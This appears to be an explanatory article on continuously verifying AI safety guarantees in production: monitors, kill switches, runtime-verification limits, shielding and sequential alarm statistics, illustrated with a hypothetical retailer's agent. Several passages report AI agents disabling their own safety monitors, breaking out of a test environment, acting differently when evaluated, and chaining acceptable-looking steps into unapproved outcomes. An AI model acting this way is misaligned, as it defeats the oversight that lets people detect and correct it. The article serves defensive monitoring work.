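# Continuous verification of AI safety guarantees in production, with alerts, kill switches and incident handling

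## What it means to verify a safety guarantee in production

Continuous verification means checking, for as long as an AI system is in production (serving real users rather than running in a test environment), whether it stays within the limits its developer or operator has promised. A safety guarantee is a promise that the system will not do something, or will do it only below a stated rate. Continuous verification also includes the response when a check fails. People receive an alert, may stop all or part of the system, and must find the cause and tell those affected.

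Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and found neither trusted standards nor a common terminology. They define monitoring broadly as any type of measurement after deployment, continuous or not, and count a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. Safety guarantees call for a narrower definition, in which a monitor is a program or model that checks a running system's inputs, outputs, actions or reasoning for violations.

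### Four promises and what would break them

A hypothetical retailer uses a language model as its customer-service agent. The agent can look up accounts and operate other software, including a tool that issues refunds. It handles one million customer sessions a day. The retailer promises four things.

- G1: no customer sees another customer's record.
- G2: no refund above $200 goes out without human approval.
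- G3: the agent gives dangerous advice (how to mix two cleaning products that together release a toxic gas, say) in at most 1 session in 100,000.
- G4: the safety classifier, a smaller model that scores conversations for harmful content, runs on every session.

G1 is an invariant, a guarantee that must hold at every moment. One counterexample breaks it, so a check can examine each event on its own, comparing the customer number on the record with the one on the session.

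G2 is an ordering rule. A $340 refund complies only if a manager approved that specific refund beforehand. Neither the refund nor the approval is a violation by itself, so the check needs the trajectory, the full sequence of steps the agent took in the session.

G3 limits the rate of dangerous answers. At a million sessions a day, it allows about ten a day, so a single one does not show that the retailer has broken the guarantee. Someone has to choose a period and count the dangerous answers in it.

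G4 is a promise about the coverage of the monitoring itself, and G3 depends on it. If the classifier stops running on a tenth of the sessions, the recorded count of dangerous answers will probably fall and the retailer's charts will improve. The retailer can detect this by comparing the number of sessions with the number of classifier results, taking the two figures from separate systems. Such gaps do occur. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI found several cases in which its agents had launched software with monitoring switched off.

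Guarantees with the same wording can also depend on very different mechanisms. Securosis' *AI Security Invariants*, a post by security analysts, separates invariants that the surrounding application enforces from those that rely on the model's prompt and guardrails. If the retailer's record service refuses every request for anyone but the logged-in customer, a user who completely tricks the agent still can't get anyone else's record through that service. If the only protection is a line in the prompt telling the agent to keep records private, G1 is much weaker, even though its wording is the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that enforced permissions can prevent some harmful actions without anyone having to identify every dangerous behaviour.

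### A guarantee is rarely a proof

In industry, "guarantee" usually means a promise backed by test results, plus some software that blocks the worst outcomes and monitoring for the rest. It seldom means a mathematical proof.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes an "assurance gap" between evidence from the laboratory and the system that people actually use. Existing proofs tend to be static reports kept outside the engineers' workflow. The kind of claim can also change between a dataset and a model trained on it. The claim that a dataset contains no personal information is either true or false. For the model, the corresponding claim is about how well it resists leaking what it has memorised, which Zhao expresses as a number between 0 and 1 that engineers estimate by attacking the model. The example is slightly odd, because a model cannot memorise personal information that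 was not in its data, but claims often change in this way from a checked fact to an estimate. Zhao's remedy, which is still a prototype, ties each safety claim to one exact version of a model or dataset, together with the test and the conditions under which the claim held.

G2 is the closest of the retailer's promises to being provable, because engineers can put ordinary code between the agent and the payment system and reason about that code. Even then, the argument holds only if there is no other route to the money. Nobody can offer anything comparable for G3.

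### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

The evidence for a safety guarantee is incomplete even on the day of release. Developers run most tests in controlled settings, and the same input can produce different outputs. Rao and colleagues also cite findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in real use.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes an instruction that the company added to its coding assistant's system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, to limit the length of the model's answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it.

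Infrastructure changes can do the same damage even when the model and prompt stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change to load balancing later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

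Both cases concern the quality of answers, and neither breached a safety guarantee. But the same mechanism could cause a breach. For example, an instruction that shortens answers could also cut the warning about the cleaning products.

Some changes come from outside the operator's organisation. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that providers of hosted models sometimes update them without publishing a list of changes, so a customer's system can drift even though the customer changed nothing. This drift produces no error message, so tools that track only errors and response times will miss it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that users also adapt their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model, which moves real traffic further from the test set. Where a second model grades the first, the grader can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention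 in clinical AI* (2026) therefore recommends re-scoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, to see whether the grader has changed. It also recommends human review of fresh cases, because the fixed set cannot show whether the grader still grades current cases reliably.

A simple statistic makes one kind of change visible. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, defines the drift between two versions of a system as

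D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

where x is a request, and g₁ and g₂ give the type of outcome that the old and the new version choose for it: answer, decline, pass to a human, carry out an action. Suppose the retailer keeps 5,000 stored requests and an update changes the outcome for 15 of them. D is then 0.003, and staff have 15 cases to read. If four of those moved from "pass to a human" to "issue refund", the update needs attention before it goes live. A value above zero is no failure in itself, since the new outcomes may be better. The statistic also misses any change in content: an agent that answers a cleaning question safely before the update and dangerously after it has "answered" both times.

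Some failures appear only in long or unusual sessions. One of the faults in Anthropic's April 2026 account arose only after a session had sat idle for over an hour. It got past human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods showed unwanted behaviour that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Individual steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to something no one would have approved. OpenAI concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

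OpenAI drew a similar lesson about security in a technical report published in August 2026, after its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face: "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." The company wrote that gaps open through human error, through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or when someone changes a system without realising that it matters for security. This is OpenAI's interpretation of its own failure, and it gave no figure for how often invariants lapse. Anthropic's two accounts do show the same pattern of harmless-looking changes that combine badly.

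### Checks before and after an action takes effect

A blocking check runs before an action takes effect and can prevent it, while a check after the fact examines what has already happened. G2 needs a blocking check because a refund is hard to recover. Either kind works for G4. The retailer can compare counts every hour, or it can withhold each reply until a classifier result exists, so that a broken classifier stops the service instead of leaving it unmonitored.

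With a blocking monitor, every check adds delay and every mistake affects a customer. A monitor's recall is the share of true violations it flags, its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are true violations. A blocking monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% would interrupt roughly 10,000 of the retailer's sessions every day. A later check can be slower and can examine the whole trajectory, but it leaves the harm in place until someone acts.

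OpenAI uses both. In the "auto-review" mode of its coding product Codex, a separate model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. Other monitors read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI aims for these monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The retailer's agent would start about 21,000 new sessions in that time. As of August 2026, OpenAI was still working towards chain-of-thought monitoring of every workload with access to tools.

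A check can also fall between the two kinds. The monitor OpenAI built for its long-running model checks the trajectory as it unfolds and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the alarm was false.

Blocking also makes the monitor harder to evaluate, because staff who read only the conversations that got through never learn what it wrongly stopped. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends sampling both rejected and accepted outputs when a model acts as judge in the live path. It also warns against measuring harm by agreement with that judge, because the judge's scoring rules may miss the harm in question.

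### Passive monitoring and active probing

Passive monitoring examines only real traffic. If no customer tries to pull up someone else's record this week, a week without violations is little evidence that G1 holds. Active probing makes such attempts deliberately to test the guarantee.

For G1 the retailer could set up two fictitious customers and have an automated attacker, logged in as one, try every trick it can find to reach the other's record. It could also put an invented order number in that record and raise an alarm if the number ever turns up in another session. For G4 it could plant a conversation that the classifier ought to flag. If no flag arrives, either the classifier is off or it has got worse, and both are worth knowing. (The retailer has to leave planted conversations out of its count for G3.)

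Probing can also reveal gaps in how a guarantee is worded, as with G2. An automated attacker that fails to get a $270 refund in one request may succeed by asking for three $90 refunds on the same order. G2 still holds as written, but the people who wrote it probably meant something stricter, and a test account is a good way for them to find the gap.

OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own "red team" agents, AI agents that play the attacker, to try to break a production environment's key invariants. Its plans for its research systems included automated probers, which regularly test whether controls work as intended, and tripwires, which set off an alert when an agent touches them. In August 2026 it was still preparing more autonomous and continuous attacks by agents, so OpenAI's report has no results on how many broken invariants such probing finds. Anthropic took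 a similar but milder step after its 2025 faults, deciding to run quality evaluations continuously on its actual production systems.

### From check to restart

Suppose the retailer's payments team adds a second refund function, for store credit. The approval check covers only the old function, and nobody notices. At 14:10 a program that compares the payment ledger with the approval log finds a $340 credit with no approval, which means G2 has failed.

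The program raises an alert that identifies the guarantee, the session and the missing approval. The alert gets a severity level, which determines who must respond and how fast. This one gets the highest level because money has left and every other session could take the same route. That level triggers a page, which calls an on-duty person immediately, at any hour. A slight rise in the G3 count might wait until morning.

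That person needs authority as well as information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that detection without usable authority to intervene may leave the hazard unchanged, and one participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' publication said it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly was found. For its own research workloads, OpenAI expects the teams it pages to pause the activity by default if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

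A responder can stop part of a system without shutting all of it down. The retailer's responder turns off only the refund tool, using a kill switch, which is a prepared way to stop a system or a defined part of it quickly and without a new software release. The agent keeps answering questions, and human staff handle refunds as the fallback. If turning off the tool doesn't contain the problem, the responder can take stronger measures as part of a graduated response, which ranges from blocking one action to shutting down the whole model.

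The repair moves the approval check into the payment service, where both functions have to pass it. The next step, root-cause analysis, is to find out why the violation happened and why nobody caught it sooner. Here the payments team did not know that a safety promise depended on the old function, and the probes had never tested the new one. A post-mortem records the causes and repairs in writing. Disclosure means telling customers, affected third parties, authorities or the public. Few people may need to be told about one unapproved credit, whereas a breach of G1 would at least concern the customer whose record someone else saw.

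Restarting is a separate decision and needs its own owner. Under its planned protocol for misaligned behaviour by its models, OpenAI will assign responsibility for approving restoration, among other decisions. The retailer would first run its probes against both refund functions, then restore the tool for a small share of sessions, and only then restore it for everyone.

OpenAI followed a similar process with its long-running model in 2026. It paused internal access, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, trained the model further and added the trajectory monitor. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards, though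 the only account of that period is its own.

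## Which guarantees a monitor can decide and a stop can enforce

A check inside the payment service would have prevented the retailer's unapproved $340 credit. For some other promises, a monitor may be able to detect a violation that no stop could have prevented. There are also promises for which no record of the running system, however long, could show that the retailer had broken them. Computer scientists who study runtime verification, the checking of a program's behaviour while it runs, have worked out many of these limits, mostly before anyone deployed a language model as an agent.

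### Traces, properties and three verdicts

A trace is the sequence of events that a system produces as it runs. For the retailer's agent, an event might be "customer 4471 logs in" or "agent pays refund 71". A property is the set of all traces that comply with some rule. A monitor takes in events one at a time and checks whether the trace belongs to that set. It is usually a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and event.

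*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) contrasts runtime verification with model checking, in which a tool examines every possible execution of a system before anyone runs it. Because runtime verification needs only the system's events, not the precise description that model checking requires, it also works on a black box, which a language model is for this purpose. The drawback is that the monitor checks only the run that actually happens.

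The trace of a live system is always unfinished, so "complies" and "does not comply" are not enough. Bauer and colleagues use three verdicts. Write u for the events so far and φ for the property. The verdict on u is

- satisfied, if every possible continuation of u complies with φ;
- violated, if no possible continuation of u complies with φ;
- not yet known, if some continuations comply and others do not.

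"Satisfied" and "violated" are final because no later event can change them, and the monitor reaches them at the earliest event that determines them. Bauer and colleagues illustrate this with a C++ rule that no thread (a strand of work that runs alongside others) may start before the program has finished initialising. The verdict is "not yet known" until one of these events happens. It then becomes "satisfied" if initialisation finished first, or "violated" if a thread started first.

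### A monitor for G2

G2, the rule about refunds above $200, has almost the same form: no payment until approval. (In the usual temporal logic, "until" also requires that the approval does come eventually. G2 doesn't, since a manager may refuse, so a careful engineer would use a weaker version of the operator.)

Each refund above $200 gets its own copy of the monitor, which has three states and starts in "waiting". If a manager approves that refund, the monitor moves to "approved" and the verdict is "satisfied". If the payment comes first, the monitor moves to "violated". No other event changes the state, and both "approved" and "violated" are permanent.

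Here are two traces, each with a $340 refund:

| Step | Trace A | Verdict on refund 71 | Trace B | Verdict on refund 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes refund 71 | Not yet known | Agent proposes refund 72 | Not yet known |
| 2 | Manager approves refund 71 | Satisfied | Manager approves refund 65 | Not yet known |
| 3 | Agent pays refund 71 | Satisfied | Agent pays refund 72 | Violated |

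In trace B, an approval comes before the payment but is for a different refund. A cruder monitor that checked for any earlier approval in the log would have let the payment through.

These verdicts apply to single refunds. A monitor can never declare G2 as a whole "satisfied" while the agent is in service, because the next session could always include an unapproved payment. The same is true of G1 and every other invariant that a future event could break. A green light on the retailer's dashboard can mean only that nobody has recorded a violation so far.

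Monitors like this need few resources to run. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but when Bauer and colleagues built monitors for specification patterns from real projects, the number of states stayed in the same range as the formula's length.

Defining the events correctly is harder. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a two-state automaton that forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file. The automaton captures that rule only if every way of sending a message counts as a "send" event, and Schneider warned that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The retailer made this mistake with store credit. The new function paid out money without producing a "pay" event, so even a correct automaton would have stayed in its waiting state.

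### Promises that no finite trace can refute

In this literature, "safety" has a narrower meaning than in "AI safety". A safety property states that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which every continuation also violates it. A liveness property is one that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy. A developer's safety guarantee may be either of these, a mixture, or neither.

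Suppose the retailer promises that every complaint is eventually answered. No finite trace refutes this promise, because a complaint that has waited three years could still be answered tomorrow. No finite trace confirms it either, because a new complaint might arrive and wait forever. The monitor for this promise therefore has a single state, and its verdict is always "not yet known". By contrast, "every complaint is answered within 24 hours" is a safety property, because the promise is broken once a complaint has gone 24 hours without an answer.

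Guarantees that a monitor can never decide are common. Bauer and colleagues took 97 usable formulas from a published collection of specification patterns. For 43 or 44 of them (the paper gives both numbers), the monitor could never reach a verdict. So a requirement can be formally precise, written by competent engineers, and still be useless for monitoring. Replacing "eventually" with a deadline often fixes this.

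Besides checking safety properties, a monitor can confirm the opposite kind of claim, that something will happen. For example, it can confirm "the agent runs its self-test at some point" as soon as the self-test happens. Bauer and colleagues prove that some properties outside these two groups are monitorable too. But deciding whether a guarantee has been broken is a different task from preventing the breach.

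### What a stop can enforce

Schneider analysed mechanisms that monitor a system's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. A kill switch that a monitor triggers automatically is one example. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

1. The mechanism observes one execution, so the rule must be one that each execution passes or fails by itself, without comparison to others.
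2. The mechanism has no knowledge of the future. It can't let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it, because the system might stop before those steps come.
3. If the mechanism rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

The first step affects G1, the promise that no customer sees another customer's record. The check that compares customer numbers enforces a rule about access, which is a safety property. But a customer can learn something about a record without seeing it. For example, when someone asks about a neighbour's order, the agent might reply "I can't discuss that order" if the order exists and "I can't find that order" if it doesn't. Neither reply looks wrong in a log. The leak is the difference between two possible runs, and a monitor observes only one of them.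 Schneider shows that no mechanism of this type can enforce a policy that forbids exactly such leaks.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents these violations, such as giving the same fixed refusal to every question about someone else's order, whether or not the order exists. The stricter rule also blocks harmless requests, such as a question about a parcel that a relative has sent. An operator can always make a guarantee easier to enforce by tightening the rule, up to the point of forbidding everything.

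The converse of Schneider's result fails: some safety properties are beyond the reach of any stop. He gave the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A mechanism can halt the program, but it can't halt time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turn this into a general distinction between controllable actions, which the mechanism can refuse, and actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

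- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. This is enforceable. The mechanism can't prevent the failure or hurry the clock, but it can refuse the login.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. This is not enforceable. The violation happens at the fourth tick, and the mechanism has no way to refuse a tick.

The 24-hour promise is of the second type. Shutting down the agent protects G2, but it leaves complaints waiting and makes a missed deadline more likely. The retailer should therefore decide beforehand which of the two promises it is prepared to break.

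Schneider's analysis also assumes that the mechanism has enough control over the system to stop it, and that the system can't interfere with the mechanism. For ordinary software, engineers can usually meet the second condition by keeping the monitor's data where the program can't write to it. This is harder with agents that launch software of their own, as OpenAI found when its agents started programs with the monitoring switched off.

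### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor can do more than halt a system. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study "edit automata", which can also suppress or insert actions. They require any enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning that its output always complies with the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant runs essentially unchanged. Switching everything off is sound but not transparent, because it also stops compliant runs.

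The extra power comes from holding back a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had gone through. Once the series turns out to be valid, the monitor releases all of it. Databases handle transactions in much the same way. Ligatti and colleagues give the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. This isn't a safety property, because a run that breaks the rule at first can still comply by performing an audit later. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to reject the first action. An edit automaton holds the actions back until the audit has happened, so without an audit they never take effect.

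The retailer could use this for refunds. If every refund needs a matching entry in the tax records, the monitor can hold the payment until the entry exists and then let both through together.

However, a monitor can't always postpone an action. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, it can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should not go out, because there is no reply unless the email was really sent. Much of a customer-service agent's work consists of sending messages and acting on the answers. A monitor can delay such a message while checking it, but it can't let the conversation continue before deciding whether to send it. A monitor also can't insert an action if it lacks the necessary credentials.

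Even without these obstacles, a monitor cannot enforce some guarantees. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With two or more resources, the openings and closings can overlap forever, so the monitor never reaches a moment when everything is closed and it can safely let through the actions it has held back. Similarly, a large retailer always has some complaints open, so an edit automaton cannot enforce "every complaint is eventually answered".

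### Handing over while recovery is still possible

Halting rarely makes an aircraft or other physical system safe. If an autopilot stops in mid-air, for example, the plane still needs to be controlled. The Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", is meant for such cases. It combines an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple baseline controller that has been proven safe, and switching logic that selects which one is in control.

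The switch to the baseline controller has to happen before the violation. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues describe the key step as finding the "recoverable region", the set of situations from which the baseline controller can guarantee recovery. Outside that region, even a well-verified baseline controller can't guarantee recovery, so the switching logic has to predict when the system is about to leave the region and hand over control before it does.

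To keep the 24-hour promise, the retailer can need to hand complaints over long before the deadline. Suppose a warehouse error produces 6,000 complaints at nine in the morning, and the fallback is a team of human staff who can answer 500 an hour. The staff need 12 hours to answer them all, so if the agent fails, the retailer has to hand the complaints over by nine in the evening. An alarm raised an hour before the deadline would leave time to answer only 500 complaints, and the other 5,500 customers would not get an answer in time. With a timely handover, the retailer can keep a promise that no stop could enforce, because the staff supply the missing answers, whereas a stop only blocks actions.

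Shielding applies the same idea to single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes it for systems that learn by trial and error. An algorithm constructs the shield from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. When the learner chooses an unsafe action, the shield replaces it. In an illustration in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the replacement is a turn to the right. The shield doesn't depend on the learner's inner workings. In all the scenarios tested in the 2017 paper, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better.

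*It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) extends shields to rules about real time, which ordinary temporal logic can't express well enough. It also states that a shield offering a choice of outputs must offer only safe ones, and must include every safe one so that it doesn't restrict the system needlessly.

For G2, a shield could step in when the agent tries to pay $340 without approval and turn the payment into a request to a manager. The customer would wait a little longer, and the agent would keep working. This is far less disruptive than switching off the refund tool, a step the retailer can reserve for cases where the shield has a gap.

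A shield requires someone to describe, at least approximately, which actions are unsafe in which situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls this the main downside of shielding. The description takes one line for a refund, but nobody has such a description for most of what a language model writes.

### When the rule itself needs judgement

Everything up to this point relies on a program being able to check whether the system has complied, given the events so far. The enforcement theorems of Ligatti and colleagues require the rule to be decidable, meaning that a program can always work out whether a finite trace complies with it. G2 meets this condition because it involves only amounts, refund numbers and approvals.

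No program correctly decides G3 for every conversation. G3 limits dangerous advice, and whether advice is dangerous depends on what the customer asked, what they are likely to do with the answer and what they have at home. Sensible reviewers will disagree about some conversations, and it isn't clear that those have a right answer.

So the retailer uses a classifier. Suppose it blocks every reply that the classifier scores above 0.8. The retailer can then fully enforce the promise that no such reply reaches a customer. This is a safety property with a decidable test, so the whole theory applies to it. But the promise is about the classifier's scores, and how close it comes to a promise about danger depends on how often the classifier is wrong, which logic cannot determine. A verdict of "violated" is also no longer final, because a human who reads the flagged reply may well decide that it was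 fine.

The rate in G3 makes a further difference, even for someone who could recognise dangerous advice without error. The retailer could mean at least three things by "at most 1 session in 100,000":

- At most ten dangerous sessions on any one day. This is a safety property, since the eleventh settles the matter. A stop after the tenth would enforce it.
- At most 1 in 100,000 in the long run. No finite trace can refute this, because enough harmless sessions afterwards would dilute any bad start.
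- A probability of at most 1 in 100,000 for each session. This isn't a property of single traces at all. Ligatti and colleagues mention a similar case, the requirement that the cryptographic keys used across all runs of a program be evenly distributed.

Most people probably have the probability in mind, and that is the version a monitor of the kind described here can't decide. The retailer can only estimate it.

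*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) treats the language model as an opaque component whose outputs a monitor supervises, and distinguishes three layers of monitoring. Syntactic monitoring filters outputs for forbidden words or patterns. Semantic monitoring enforces domain-specific rules. RvLLM, for example, checks responses against such rules and tries again or abstains if a check fails. Predictive monitoring tries to anticipate violations. Pro2Guard, now usually called ProbGuard, does this by modelling an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them, and calculating the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

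The syntactic layer has an exact test, but the test is a poor match for the guarantee. A filter for the names of two cleaning products would miss a reply that used brand names, and it would block a warning never to mix them. The predictive layer produces a probability instead of an exact verdict, and that probability is only as good as the chain behind it. Ferrando's vision paper has no experiments of its own, but it takes the firm position that monitor construction and rule enforcement must remain formal, even where language models help to draft the rules. When a model's suggestions prove unreliable, the system should discard them and fall back on classical monitoring.

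Schneider's approach of enforcing a stricter rule is useful here too. The retailer can't define dangerous advice, but it can require that whenever the agent opens a cleaning product's page, its next reply includes the manufacturer's safety text word for word. A program can check that without any judgement, so the retailer no longer has to rely mainly on the classifier for this one known danger. The rule will add the text to many conversations that don't need it, and it won't catch bad advice about ladders.

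### Monitoring the assumptions

Even a carefully argued guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can check these as well as the guarantee itself. The handover at nine in the evening was correct only if the staff answer 500 complaints an hour. If half the team is ill and the rate drops to 300, the same 6,000 complaints take 20 hours and the handover has to come by one in the afternoon. To raise the alarm before any customer has waited too long, a monitor needs to check the staff's speed and not just the deadline.

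Assumptions matter most where the guarantee is a proof. Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, combines a mathematical model of the AI system's environment, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system stays safe according to the model, or bounds the probability that it does. Such a proof applies to the real world only as far as the model describes it accurately. A natural safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a fallback when they diverge. This doesn't help with G3, where the problem starts with the formal statement of what counts as safe.

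Most operators will instead have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A dynamic safety case changes with the system, unlike the traditional static document. In Zhao's proposed framework, the claims form a graph in which some depend on others. For example, the claim that a question-answering system is truthful holds only while two other claims do: that its source data have passed certification, and that its search component finds enough of the relevant documents. Zhao's example sets the search threshold at 0.90, so if a new measurement gives 0.85, the claim of truthfulness lapses automatically.

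Zhao's prototype uses the graph to block the release of a new version. An operator could in principle also feed it measurements from live traffic, but the thresholds would need more care because live measurements fluctuate. Zhao's rules for combining evidence also need scrutiny. One suggestion is that when two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, the pair should get the lower score. This convention is cautious, but the lower score is not a guaranteed lower bound, because the pair can do worse than either model if an attack fools the two models in different cases and ties count as failures.

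UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, has a related tool, the safety performance indicator. This is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the operator has evidence that the claim is false, even if no accident has happened.

G2 could use one, because it requires a manager's approval on the assumption that managers look at a refund before they approve it. The retailer could measure the share of approvals that come within two seconds of the request and set a threshold of 5%. If the share rises to 40%, managers are probably approving refunds without reading them. The automaton for G2 would not report a violation, since every payment has its approval.

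## The statistics of violation rates and alert thresholds

Read as a probability, G3 means that each session has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing dangerous advice. The retailer estimates the actual chance by judging sessions, counting the dangerous ones and calculating which rates would plausibly produce that count.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose reviewers judge n sessions and find nothing dangerous. If the true rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. To find it, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

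n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

The retailer needs about 300,000 clean sessions to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000. The agent handles that many in a little over seven hours, but a person reviewing one session a minute for seven hours a day would need about 700 working days. The bound also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they miss half of all dangerous answers, 300,000 apparently clean sessions give a bound of 2 in 100,000, twice what the retailer promised.

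A system whose true rate is below the limit can easily fail this test. If the true rate is half the limit, the chance of seeing no dangerous sessions in 300,000 is only 22%, and at a tenth of the limit it is 74%. The retailer can still pass after one dangerous session, but the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so it needs 474,000 sessions in total with no second violation.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose the retailer has measured its old model at 1 dangerous session in 50,000 and has seen 30,000 clean sessions from a new one. The new model's upper bound is 1 in 10,000, which looks five times worse only because the retailer has tested it less.

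### Why frequent looks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test fixes the sample size in advance. G3 allows an average of ten violations in a day's million sessions, and chance alone would produce 16 or more on about 5% of days. So if staff declare G3 broken at 16 or more violations, the false-alarm rate is about 5%, provided they check the count only once, at the end of the day.

Staff with a live dashboard check it constantly, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, reproduces figures that Peter Armitage and colleagues published in 1969 for a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate is 14.2% after 5 evenly spaced looks at the accumulating data, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that anyone who keeps watching and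 stops at the first significant result will eventually get one, even when nothing is wrong.

The traditional remedy is a stricter threshold. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives an example where ten looks at the data raise a 5% false alarm rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. But the number of looks must be chosen beforehand, and a monitor that runs for years has no such number. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also tried dividing the permitted error among an endless series of looks, which controls false alarms but makes the test much weaker.

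### A test that staff can read at any time

Sequential tests solve the problem by accumulating evidence in a way that stays valid whenever someone reads it. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945. It compares two specific rates, here the promised 1 in 100,000 and a bad rate of 1 in 10,000. The evidence starts at 1, and after every session the monitor multiplies it by the probability of what happened under the bad rate, divided by its probability under the promised rate:

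- dangerous session: 0.0001 / 0.00001 = 10
- clean session: 0.9999 / 0.99999 ≈ 0.99991

Each violation therefore multiplies the evidence by 10, and each clean session lowers it very slightly. It takes about 25,600 clean sessions, or 37 minutes of traffic, to cancel one violation. The retailer raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1,000. In this invented run, that happens at the fifth dangerous session:

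| Session number | Evidence just before | Evidence after the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| 11,000 | 3.7 | 37 |
| 24,000 | 11.5 | 115 |
| 29,000 | 74 | 735 |
| 33,000 | 513 | 5,130 (alarm) |

Staff may look at the evidence as often as they like, and a bet shows why. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) puts this betting interpretation at the centre of the subject. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against G3, and the evidence at any moment is the money she has. If the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the bets are fair, and if it is lower, they favour the house. In either case, whenever she chooses to stop, she will have at most $1 on average. So her chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If it were higher, she could stop on reaching $1,000 and average more than $1. This is Ville's inequality, which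 *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states in general form: while the guarantee holds, the chance that the evidence ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Statisticians call any running measure of evidence with this property an e-process.

If the rate has risen to 1 in 10,000, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.0001 × 2.303 − 0.00009 ≈ 0.00014 per session, and it must rise by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to trigger the alarm. By Wald's approximation, this takes about 49,000 sessions, which is 71 minutes at full coverage or about five days if the retailer judges only 1% of sessions. The approximation is slightly optimistic because the evidence usually jumps past 1,000 instead of landing on it. Allowing for the jump gives about 55,600 sessions, which is 80 minutes at full coverage or 5.6 days at 1%.

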